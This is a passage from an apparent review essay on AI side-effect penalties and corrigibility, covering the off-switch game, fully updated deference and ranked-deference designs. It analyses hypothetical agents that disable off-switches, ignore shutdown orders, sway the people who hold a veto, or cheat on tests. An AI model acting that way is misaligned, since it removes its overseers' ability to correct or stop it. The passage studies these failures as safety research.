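| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
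| Full method | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Looks only one step ahead | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Penalises only losses | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Compares with the starting state | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| Compares with never having acted | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |

The failure in the third row comes from a delay. The agent has two steps to disable the off-switch. If it does nothing on the first, it can still disable the switch on the second, so comparing single steps shows hardly any difference. Suppose an auxiliary reward gives 1 for every step the agent stays on. At the γ of 0.996 used here, disabling the switch is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 250 and waiting one step is worth 249, so the penalty reflects a difference of 1 instead of 250. The full method uses a model of the world to compare what happens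 if the agent keeps doing nothing afterwards.

λ also has a hard ceiling in these worlds. Reaching the goal ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary value to zero, so the penalty fraction equals 1 and the goal is worth 1 − λ. Above λ = 1, the agent never finishes its task.

### Inferring preferences from the state of the world

Both penalties discourage changes that people want as well as those they don't. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) looked for evidence of which changes matter. If people have already arranged a room to their liking, as the 2016 prior assumes, its state is evidence of their preferences. An intact vase on a busy route suggests somebody has been walking around it.

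The method assumes that the person, Alice, chose each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a;\theta)}$, where θ holds the weights of her reward and Q is the value of the action under that reward. The robot sees only the final state $s_0$, so it adds up the probabilities of every history τ that could have led there, and then picks the weights that make $s_0$ most likely:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid \theta), \qquad \theta_{\text{Alice}} = \arg\max_\theta\, \log p(s_0 \mid \theta).$$

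It then maximises $\theta_{\text{Alice}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{spec}}$, where $\theta_{\text{spec}}$ is the reward that the designer wrote.

Suppose Alice would have broken the vase by now with probability 0.8 if she didn't care about it and 0.1 if she did. Finding the vase intact then multiplies the odds that she cares by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. If she never goes near the vase, it stays intact whether or not she cares about it, and the odds don't change.

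Shah and colleagues compared this agent with two others. One is penalised for any departure from the starting state. The other uses *relative reachability*, a penalty for making states harder to reach than if the agent had done nothing.

| World | Written reward only | Penalty on departures | Relative reachability | Inference from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on Alice's route | fails | passes | passes | passes |
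| Moving toy train | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Apples to harvest, no written reward | fails | fails | fails | passes |
| Train needs a battery, reward mentions the train | passes | only with a small penalty | only with a small penalty | passes |
| Train needs a battery, reward omits the train | fails | fails | fails | passes |
| Vase far from Alice's route | fails | passes | passes | fails |

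The battery worlds show the main advantage. Using up a battery is irreversible, so both penalties discourage it, but the robot can infer from a missing battery and a running train that Alice wants the train to keep running. The last row shows the disadvantage. When the robot knew where Alice had started, it learned nothing about a vase she had no reason to pass, and broke it. With a uniform prior over her starting place, it also considered histories in which she would have passed the vase.

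The robot in the table also ends up with a single estimate of Alice's weights, so it has no measure of uncertainty to make it cautious. For the far-away vase, it estimated a weight close to zero and treated that estimate as certain. Shah and colleagues derived a version that samples from the whole posterior, but it was noisy and slow.

These experiments relied on hand-written features and a known model of the world, and the robot could enumerate every possible history. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the enumeration with learned models that run backwards in time, predicting which action and earlier state led to the present one. The method then simulates forwards from that past under its current estimate of the reward and adjusts the estimate until the two simulations match. For example, if the estimate favours broken vases, a vase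 that stayed intact in the backward simulation breaks in the forward one, so the method lowers the reward for breaking it. In simulated robots, this sometimes recovered a skill such as balancing on one leg from a single observed state, which included the speed of every joint. A state can still be misleading. If Bob's room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, the mess is weak evidence of how he would like the room to be.

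### Choosing a baseline

Each of the usual baselines has a known failure.

An agent penalised for departures from the starting state can resist changes that it did not cause, as Amodei and colleagues predicted. In Shah and colleagues' train world, such an agent broke the toy train at once, because a broken train stays where it is. When Turner and colleagues' method used the starting state as its baseline, the agent stopped a pallet from reaching a person.

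A designer can penalize an agent for changing the world, compared with how the world would be if the agent had never acted. But suppose the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would otherwise have fallen and broken, so keeping it intact counts as a change, and the agent collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Turner and colleagues recommend comparing, at every step, acting now with doing nothing from now on. Once the vase has been rescued, leaving it alone counts as doing nothing, so the agent isn't penalized for it.

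Krakovna and colleagues advise against that solution. In their example, an agent has to leave a house to go to a shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. A stepwise penalty counts the broken vase against the agent when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so the agent has no reason to use a step to close the door. It would have a reason if the penalty compared the outcome with what would have happened had the agent never acted.

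The agent should undo its own action in the house but not at the conveyor belt, because opening the door was only a means to its task, whereas saving the vase was the task itself. Krakovna and colleagues suggest comparing the current state with what would have happened if the agent had never acted, and rewarding every state in which the task is complete instead of giving a single reward for completing it. The agent would then lose reward by putting the vase back. This seems the better compromise, since the designer has to describe only the task and not everything the agent should leave alone.

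"Doing nothing" may also have no clear meaning, or it may be dangerous. A designer could instead use a trusted policy as the baseline, such as an experienced gardener's usual round. But if she walks through a flower bed that she is about to replant, the baseline includes trampled flowers, and a robot that tramples them in another season is not penalized. If she also waters the plants on her way, a robot sent to deliver a parcel is penalized unless it waters them too. Krakovna and colleagues intend the baseline to describe what happens by default, which may not be safe or useful, and they leave open how to choose it.

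### Larger worlds and language-model agents

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) described side effects as a large and unsolved problem and introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die according to their neighbours and small disturbances can spread. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried attainable utility preservation in SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward. They trained a neural network to compress random observations into one number and used that number as the auxiliary reward. They measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed green cell patterns that its task reward ignored.

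The results varied between tasks. Where new cells kept appearing at random, the agent caused 39% of the side effects that the same learning algorithm caused without the penalty, and earned 11% more reward. In a simpler building task, it caused 28% of the side effects. With more green cells in the way, it caused 63% and earned less reward. In a task that involved removing cells, three quarters of the side effects remained. A plain penalty on departures from the starting state led to fewer side effects in two of the three tasks where nothing moved by itself, and about as many in the third. Where new cells kept appearing, the agent with this plain penalty wandered about and usually earned nothing.

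These comparisons tested agents in the worlds they had trained in. In further runs on the simpler building task, the penalty still reduced side effects when every episode took place in a new world. With a much larger λ, the agent stopped moving.

A version for language-model agents comes from Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They replaced the auxiliary values with scores $q_i$ from smaller language models acting as overseers. The agent picks the action with the highest

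$$U(s,a) - \lambda_t \sum_i \big|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\big|,$$

where U is the main model's own rating of the action and $a_0$ is a cautious baseline action. After each action, the method observes the loss $\ell_t$, which is 0 if the action did no avoidable harm, and updates $\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \tau)$, where τ is the rate of harm that the designer will tolerate. With η = 0.1 and τ = 5%, one violation raises λ by 0.095 and each clean action lowers it by 0.005, so λ holds steady at one violation in 20 actions. The designer no longer has to guess the right λ in advance.

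Overman and Bayati tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which players can often gain by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 judged matters such as honesty and harm. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 actions in one game.

| Setting | Violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
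| 15% tolerated | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| 10% tolerated | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| 5% tolerated | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |

Cutting violations by about two fifths did not measurably reduce the reward, but stricter settings eliminated much of it. The method also stayed close to its targets when the researchers told a coding agent to plant security flaws.

Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm stays at or below τ if the baseline action is always harmless and every other action receives some penalty. Because of the second condition, the proof doesn't cover the shared mistakes that ensembles are prone to. If all five overseers score a harmful action the same as the baseline, its penalty is zero at any λ. In the games, Sonnet 4.5 also counted the violations, and these counts determined both the baseline action and the loss. Any kind of harm that Sonnet 4.5 failed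 to recognise would therefore not appear in the results. The researchers add that controlling an average rate is a poor safeguard against very rare disasters.

### Adding other agents' interests

An agent that preserves its own abilities protects other people only as far as their abilities resemble its own. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) shows this in a simulated kitchen that a second agent uses after the first. In one case, the first agent cooks with peanuts and the second is allergic to them. If the first agent considers only its own future tasks, it gives the kitchen a one-step clean, which is enough for itself but leaves the second agent unable to cook. In another case, a tall agent puts the salt back on the top shelf, which it can easily reach, and a shorter agent then needs an extra step to get the salt.

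*Be Considerate* (2021), by the same researchers, sets out their alternative more fully. The agent holds a probability distribution P over value functions V, each of which gives the total reward that somebody else could expect to obtain from a given state. When the agent's action ends its task in state s′, its reward becomes

$$\alpha_1\,r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_V P(V)\,V(s'),$$

and before that it is simply $\alpha_1 r_1$, where $r_1$ is the agent's own reward. The *caring coefficients* $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set the balance. An agent with $\alpha_2 = 0$ is selfish, and one with $\alpha_1 = 0$ ignores its own reward. Without discounting, the basic future-task reward is a special case in which every V describes the agent itself.

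In one experiment, two agents had to build a box in a workshop with a single key. One followed a fixed routine, and the other learned how to behave around it.

| Weight on the other agent, with α₁ = 1 | What the first agent does | Its reward | The other's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | returns the key | −25 | −33 | −58 |
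| Above 1 | lets the other go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 and raises the other's by 90, so it becomes worthwhile once $\alpha_2$ exceeds 1/90. Letting the other go first lowers the first agent's reward by 8 and raises the other's by 8, so it takes a weight above 1 and adds nothing to the total. When the agents worked one after the other, a high enough weight made the first agent carry extra materials for the second, and the first agent lost more reward than the second gained. A small weight on the other agent's reward therefore achieved most of the benefit here.

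Using the average over value functions rewards the agent for helping others as well as for avoiding harm. Using the minimum instead protects whoever would do worst. A third rule replaces V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, so the agent gets no credit for leaving others better off than they were at the start. In one example, six agents share a doll, and the first agent decides where to leave it. Under the average, it leaves the doll near most of the others. Under the minimum, it leaves the doll as close as possible to the agent furthest away. Under the third rule, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would inconvenience one of the others.

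### Who counts and where the distribution comes from

The agent gives no weight to anyone whose interests appear in none of the value functions. In another example from *Be Considerate*, the shortest way to an exit crosses a garden, and its owner loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through. The agent's behavior depends on the weight the designer gives the owner before the agent learns anything. If the weight is 0, the agent takes the short cut. If it is 1, the agent walks around. If it is 10, the agent spends 50 points on a fence, which protects the garden but forces a third agent to take the long way too.

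A weight's effect also depends on the units of reward. If the owner's loss were 200 points instead of 20, a weight of 1 would have the same effect as a weight of 10 does now. Different agents' rewards have no common scale, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that choosing coefficients to correct for this may be difficult. The agent also takes account of others only when its task ends, so it may gain by never finishing if their prospects look bad. The researchers rule this out when there is no discounting, every step of the agent's own task has a negative reward, and some policy always finishes.

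The kitchen and workshop experiments leave open where a realistic distribution over other people's values would come from. In most of them, the first agent knew the other's value function exactly, so the results show what consideration would achieve if that problem were already solved. If the distribution omitted allergies, the considerate agent would still clean the kitchen inadequately.

A robot could infer part of the distribution from the state of the world, but this favours the people who arranged that world. The robot can learn something about whoever put the salt away from where they put it. A new tenant who can't reach the shelf has left no trace in the kitchen, so a robot that learns from the kitchen's present state has no more evidence about her than it had about the vase that Alice never passed.

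## When an agent should let a human veto its action

A robot can't infer a new tenant's preferences from a kitchen she hasn't used, but she can still object when it is about to do something she dislikes. Her veto would protect her only if the robot lets her use it. An agent that maximises a fixed reward has a reason not to let her, because it gets no more reward once someone switches it off. Researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. They hope that an agent unsure of what people want would accept a veto without a special rule, because the veto helps it do what they want.

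### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) reduces the problem to a single decision. A robot is considering an action worth U to a human. The human knows U but can't write her preferences down, so the robot has only a probability distribution over U. The robot moves first, and its goal is to get the human as much value as possible.

| Robot's move | Human's reply | Value to the human |
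|---|---|---|
| Acts at once, bypassing her | none | U |
| Switches itself off | none | 0 |
| Proposes the action and waits | lets it go ahead | U |
| Proposes the action and waits | switches the robot off | 0 |

A rational human lets the action go ahead when U is at least zero and stops it otherwise, so waiting is worth max(U, 0). Whatever U turns out to be, this is at least as much as U and at least as much as 0. The same must hold on average:

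$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max\big(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\big).$$

The left side is the value of deferring to the human, and the right side is the best the robot can do alone. Deferring to a rational, informed human therefore never lowers expected value.

To see how much the robot gains, write G for the average benefit of the action, counting harmful outcomes as zero, and L for the average harm, counting good outcomes as zero:

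$$G = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)], \qquad L = \mathbb{E}[\max(-U,0)], \qquad \mathbb{E}[U] = G - L.$$

Waiting is worth G, so it beats acting by L and switching off by G. The robot's incentive to wait is the smaller of L and G. This incentive is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, so even a robot that is 99% sure of its plan has some reason to wait.

The earlier proof that an agent can replace its uncertainty with an average doesn't apply here, because the human's reply depends on the true reward. If the human were replaced by random lightning that spared the robot with probability p, waiting would be worth p × E[U]. This is never more than the better of acting immediately and switching off, so the robot would gain nothing by waiting.

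### Booking a hotel

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example by Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob is an AI assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. In one case he is unsure whether she would like it, and in the other he is fairly confident. In both, he considers every value within a range equally likely.

| | Unsure Rob | Confident Rob |
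|---|---|---|
| Value of the hotel to Alice | −40 to 60 | −10 to 90 |
| Chance that she wants it | 60% | 90% |
| Booking at once | 10 | 40 |
| Asking first | 0.6 × 30 = 18 | 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 |
| Gain from asking | 8 | 0.5 |

Asking is better in both cases, but Rob gains very little from it when he is confident. The theorem guarantees only that the gain is never negative, and Alice's mistakes or the time she spends answering can easily outweigh a small gain.

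### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether or not she wants the hotel. Asking is then worth (1 − e)G − eL. For the unsure Rob, G is 18 and L is 8, so asking is worth 18 − 26e. This is better than booking at once only if Alice errs less than about 31% (8/26) of the time. For the confident Rob, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, so he stops asking once she errs more than about 1.2% of the time.

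In general, a robot that would otherwise act should ask only if e is below L/(G + L). The more certain the robot is that its plan is good, the smaller L becomes and the more reliable the human has to be. A robot that is completely certain its plan is good gains nothing from asking a perfectly rational human and ignores anyone less reliable.

The two kinds of mistake matter very differently. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow any distribution over U and a separate error rate for good and bad actions. If Alice vetoes a share v of the hotels she would like and approves a share m of those she would dislike, asking is worth

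$$(1-v)\,G - m\,L.$$

The theorem as printed uses the wrong probability in its last term, but its proof uses the right one. If Alice never vetoes a good hotel, the confident Rob should ask her even if she approves 90% of the bad ones, because asking is worth 40.05. If she vetoes every bad hotel but also 2% of the good ones, asking is worth only 39.7 and he should book at once. Mistaken vetoes therefore discourage a confident robot from asking much more than careless approvals do. A designer could make deference more attractive by letting people see clearly what they are about to stop, or by letting them reverse a veto.

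Constant error rates are also a harsh assumption, since people probably make more mistakes when little is at stake. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and their co-authors modelled this with a human who lets the action go ahead with probability

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}},$$

where a larger β means a less reliable human. At β = 5, Alice gives the wrong answer 27% of the time about a hotel worth 5 to her, but almost never about one worth 50. With the confident Rob's beliefs, her overall error rate is 6.3%, about five times the limit above. Yet asking is worth about 40.2, so he should still ask, because most of her mistakes are about hotels that hardly matter.

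If the robot's belief is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait becomes

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(\text{correction}),$$

where a correction means that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the corrections were random, like the lightning. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the human's approval responds to the real value of the action.

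Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it should do and the toddler has little idea, so the toddler shouldn't be able to reach an off switch. This seems right, but the same reasoning would be dangerous if the car were wrongly sure of its route and an adult passenger were shouting at it to stop.

In the researchers' simulation, making a robot more uncertain than its evidence warranted strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less valuable to the customer. A designer sold robots to customers whose preferences varied. Each robot got a noisy reading of its customer's preference, and the designer could exaggerate the noise. The robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Exaggerating the noise reduced its value more steeply when it had more actions to choose from, because a robot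 that is too uncertain also proposes the wrong ones.

### A binding veto or only advice

Asking is different from deferring if the robot can ignore the answer. Suppose Alice misleads the confident Rob 2% of the time, perhaps because of a bad phone line or because she isn't honest with herself about what she wants. He hears her reject the hotel. The chance that she wants it anyway is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.02}{0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.98} \approx 16\%,$$

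and on average booking is still worth about 2.8. If he is free to choose, he books it. Neth uses this case to separate two things that the original analysis treated as one. Listening to Alice and then doing as he likes is worth 40 to Rob, the same as not asking, while promising to obey her is worth about 39.7.

Neth accepts that Rob is right to overrule an answer that is probably a mistake, if Rob's prior beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from writing the correct reward, and a correct prior over human preferences is presumably just as hard to write. For any error rate above zero, there is some level of confidence at which Rob stops deferring. Neth thinks this matters most for irreversible actions. For example, a robot that was confident enough would carry out, without asking, a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange.

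Neth also objects that some agents may not value information. The off-switch theorem resembles a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. Good assumed that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, so a real agent can at best approximate it. An agent that gives any probability to updating wrongly should sometimes refuse free information, because it might draw the wrong conclusion.

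An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes can also prefer not to learn, since the evidence might mislead it. Pessimism can therefore make an agent less willing to defer. If the confident Rob judges every option by its worst outcome, booking scores −10 and switching himself off scores 0. Asking also scores −10 if Alice might approve a hotel she would hate. So he switches himself off without asking. This does no harm here but doesn't help Alice, and it would be harmful in a job where doing nothing is dangerous.

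Nobody knows yet what advanced agents will look like, but Neth sees a substantial probability that they will fail to defer, partly because people often send misleading signals about what they want. Neth leaves it to defenders of the off-switch result to show that such failures would be very unlikely in practice.

### When asking has a cost

The original game also assumes that asking loses no reward. If each question reduces the reward by c, the robot should ask only when L is greater than c. The unsure Rob would accept a c of up to 8, and the confident Rob up to 0.5. Alice's mistakes lower these limits. If she errs 10% of the time, the unsure Rob's expected reward from asking, before subtracting c, is 15.4, so his limit falls to 5.4.

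In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) list three assumptions whose failure can make the robot stop deferring: feedback is free, the human is rational, and the game is played only once. (CIRL, short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an early name for assistance games.) They warn against expecting such formal results to carry over to real systems.

They also suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree, because an agent that falls short of the ideal may still defer where it could do the most damage. A 10% chance of losing 5 points justifies giving up as much as 0.5 points to get an answer, while a 1% chance of losing 10,000 points justifies giving up as much as 100. The robot would therefore stop asking about trivial matters long before it stopped asking about disasters, provided that it considers the disaster possible.

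### When the agent has learned all it can

The incentive to ask shrinks as the robot learns. Suppose Rob studies Alice's past trips and narrows the value of the hotel to between −2 and 38. The average harm L is now 0.05. An answer would be worth at most 0.05 to him, and he would stop asking if Alice erred more than about 0.3% of the time.

Critics of assistance games raise the problem of *fully updated deference*. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as an argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put to Russell's research centre at Berkeley. The agent has reason to defer because humans know something about its real goal that it doesn't. But it can do better than let them switch it off if it keeps running, watches people until it has learned what they know, and then pursues the goal itself. Once it has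 nothing more to learn, it has no reason to defer.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and their co-authors conceded a version of this point. The human's decision is the only source of information in their game, and if there were others, the robot might disable its switch, learn what it needed and then decide. Suppose the unsure Rob can read a diary that shows exactly how much Alice would value the hotel. Disabling the switch and reading the diary is worth 18 points, the same as asking Alice if she never errs. If she errs 10% of the time, the diary is worth 2.6 points more than asking her.

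A defender of the approach can answer that Alice loses nothing in this example, because Rob books the hotel exactly when she would want it. On this view, the agent stops deferring only when deference is no longer useful. An agent that really knows what people want doesn't need their veto, and an agent that still has much to learn has a reason to keep people around and pay attention to them.

The answer works if the agent's conclusions are correct. The essay on fully updated deference imagines an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. It has good reason to ask people which colour they prefer, but not whether they want paperclips, because none of its hypotheses includes the possibility that they don't. The agent in the earlier example, which gave odds of 640 million to one in favour of a false hypothesis about long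 and short answers, would be equally hard to correct. The objection is therefore best understood as a warning that uncertainty protects people while the agent is learning, and that this protection ends whether or not the agent has learned the right thing.

### When the reward function is wrong

An agent with a faulty reward function may ignore vetoes from the start. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows this with a choice between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. The parameter θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action either gains 2 or loses 50, and only the human knows which.

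Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the programmers made a sign error, which would make the agent value the risky action at 2 + 52θ. With this error, the agent expects either 2 or 54 from the risky action, both better than the safe action. It is still uncertain about θ and still treats the human's instructions as evidence about it, but that evidence can't change its choice, so it ignores even an order to shut down.

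The fault coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases, and each of these costs 50 points. If everything else goes as well as possible, the expected reward is

$$0.5 \times 2 + 0.45 \times 1 - 0.05 \times 50 = -1.05.$$

No strategy on the human's part can make this agent worth running.

Carey then considers an agent whose code forces it to obey any shutdown order. The human can ask for the safe action and shut the agent down if it takes the risky one. A sound agent then earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. In this example, a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs does better than an incentive derived from them.

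The fixed rule fails if the agent can find a route on which nobody can press the button. Carey examines two ways of removing the agent's incentive to avoid the button. One is a large reward for shutting down, but then the agent shuts itself down even when its reward function is correct. The other, called *utility indifference*, gives the agent as much reward for shutting down as it would have received by continuing. In the version Carey analyses, the agent accepts shutdown if avoiding the button has even a slight disadvantage, but avoids the button if doing so has even a slight benefit, such as letting the agent reuse the button's parts.

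*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* points out in reply to Carey that any method fails if somebody implements it wrongly. This is a fair defence of assistance games as a research programme, but it is a weak argument for using them as an off switch, because people need an off switch most when somebody has implemented something wrongly. Carey suggests looking for designs in which shutdown depends on one small module that engineers can verify, rather than on the whole prior and reward function being right.

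### When the agent knows something the human doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant, but real agents often know things that their supervisors don't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) found that such an agent may act without waiting for the human's decision, even if the human is perfectly rational.

In their example, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has a piece of code that is compatible with only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these values:

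| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits for permission. On version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so the human stops it. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she allows it. The expected value of always waiting is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The assistant does best by running legacy code at once and waiting only when the code is modern. The human still stops it on version 1.0 and allows it on version 2.0. This policy avoids the crash, which has a payoff of −5, and keeps the gain of 3, so the expected value is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The assistant does better partly because the human can now infer from its waiting that the code is modern.

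It would be natural to try to restore deference by giving the human more information, but this can have the opposite effect. In a variant of the game, there are three equally likely versions and two types of code:

| Her system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If she can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant's best policy is always to wait. She stops the code on 1.0 and 1.1 and allows it on 2.0, for an expected value of 1. If she can see the full number, the assistant's best policy is to run type A at once and wait only for type B. She then stops type B only on version 1.0, and the expected value rises to 4/3. The extra information would help her even if the assistant always waited, since the expected value would be 7/6, but the best policy involves less deference. Garber and colleagues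 also give an example in which an assistant with less information defers less.

The obvious remedy is for the assistant to share what it knows. In the first game, if it reports the type of code with every request, she can allow the two good combinations and stop the two bad ones. The expected value is then (3 + 5)/4 = 2, and the assistant loses nothing by always waiting. The researchers prove that if an agent can pass on everything it has observed, at least one optimal policy always defers. Limited communication is less reliable. In some games they constructed, allowing the assistant one more possible message changed the optimal policy from always waiting to hardly ever waiting.

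These results cover the best possible pair of policies in a single round, where asking the human a question does not lower the payoff. The researchers leave open how often such games arise in practice. They think it matters that the agent sometimes acts alone, even if this gives the human the highest payoff, because the payoff in the model, like any proxy, may leave out things that people care about.

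The human in the optimal pair must also correctly interpret the assistant's choice to wait. If she ignores what that choice reveals, giving her more information can lower the payoff. An assistant that maximises the payoff may then keep her less informed, which is undesirable in a system she is supposed to supervise.

### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, takes a different approach and makes deference a goal in its own right. The agent has five separate utilities, with weights $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$ in descending order:

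| Weight | What the agent gains by |
|---|---|
| α₁ | waiting for approval |
| α₂ | keeping the off switch usable |
| α₃ | saying only true things |
| α₄ | preserving its ability to pursue other goals |
| α₅ | doing its task |

The fourth is a version of attainable utility preservation. The first gives +1 for waiting and −1 for acting or switching itself off, so acting without approval costs the agent 2α₁. If the task utility lies between −B and B, the most that the agent could gain elsewhere by acting is 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅. The agent therefore always waits if

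$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\,\alpha_5.$$

For example, with B = 10 and weights of 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1, the agent loses 86 by acting alone and can gain at most 85. This comparison doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs about what people want or on the human's reliability. Similar conditions on the other weights ensure that the agent puts honesty and caution ahead of usefulness.

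This avoids the problem in the file-deletion game. The agent always waits, and the best remaining way to improve its task utility is to give the human true and useful information. If the agent's language can describe the type of code, the agent should report the type, which brings the expected value to 2.

The drawback is that the agent also defers to people who are bad at deciding, such as the toddler. If Alice errs 10% of the time, the confident Rob gets 36.4 by always asking, compared with 40 for booking at once. But that comparison assumes that his confidence is justified. Suppose the hotel is really worth −40 to her and he doesn't know it. Booking then loses her 40, while asking loses her 4 on average. If those are the only two possibilities, the designer should make Rob ask whenever the chance that his beliefs are wrong in this way is above about 9%. Rob can't make this calculation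 himself, because he thinks his beliefs are right. This is the best argument for imposing deference from outside instead of waiting for it to follow from the agent's uncertainty.

Deference also doesn't guarantee good results. Nayebi proves that an agent can be fully corrigible and still do harm on average if the human approves harmful actions. Benefit is guaranteed only if the human stops the agent whenever she expects its action to do more harm than shutting it down would.

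The more serious doubts are about practice, where the five utilities would be learned approximations. Nayebi bounds the chance of a violation in proportion to their largest error over every possible history. Learned rewards tend to be most wrong in the unusual situations that optimisation leads to, so this error could be large even when the average error is tiny. The deference term has the highest weight, so the agent would also gain the most by exploiting any flaw in it.

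The extension to many steps has a further weakness. It requires the margin protecting the caution term, which is at most α₄, to exceed

$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\big(\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5\big),$$

where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts reward one step ahead. The first three weights are all larger than α₄, so the bracket is more than 4α₄. The condition can hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is below 1, which means that γ is below 1/9. An agent like that cares about the next step less than a ninth as much as the present one. The side-effect experiments described earlier used values of 0.99 and above. As it stands, the guarantee over many steps covers only agents that are almost indifferent to the future, and those have little reason to resist shutdown anyway.

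The idea of ranking deference above the task doesn't depend on this proof. But Nayebi's case for it is theoretical, and experiments would have to show whether a trained model keeps to that ranking when its task gives it a strong reason not to.

### Do today's models fit the game?

The off-switch theorem applies to an agent that tries to maximise what a human wants, is uncertain what that is, and treats her veto as evidence about it. Standard training doesn't directly aim for any of these three properties. Even when an ensemble scores a language model's responses, the policy need not represent the disagreement among the ensemble's members. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected utility.

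A trained model may still stop and ask for permission because human raters or automatic graders rewarded it for doing so. This habit doesn't come from uncertainty, so the theorem gives no reason to expect it in situations unlike those in training. The cheating METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol is also easier to explain as pursuing a score than as trying to find out what the testers wanted.

The same doubt applies to the argument that such systems will resist a veto. Clark (2026) argues in an August preprint, *The Veto Variable*, that human oversight is a constant disadvantage to any capable agent that treats its goal as settled, because people may stop it before it succeeds. Clark accepts the off-switch result under its usual conditions and expects an agent that is uncertain about its goal to prefer deference. Clark acknowledges that researchers disagree about how common settled goals are in real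 systems.

Clark's definition of "settled" is useful because it includes the agent's confidence in its own competence. An agent that knows exactly what people want may still doubt its plan for achieving it, which gives it a reason to value someone who catches its errors. Developers may find this doubt easier to produce than doubt about human values, since they can often check whether a plan worked.

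Clark also points out that an agent can escape a veto without disabling its off switch. It can make people less likely to use the switch, for instance by influencing the few who control it. The off-switch game excludes this possibility by assuming that the human knows U. In practice, supervisors often depend on the agent's own account of what it plans to do, so they need another way to check that account.

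A designer can test a model's behaviour without knowing what goes on inside it. The designer gives the model many tasks like the hotel booking, with known values, and varies one condition at a time.

| What the designer varies | An agent that fits the game | A trained habit of asking |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harm rises | asks more | asks about as often |
| Asking becomes more expensive | asks less | asks about as often |
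| The human becomes less reliable | asks less | asks about as often |
| The model learns more about the human's wishes | asks less | asks about as often |

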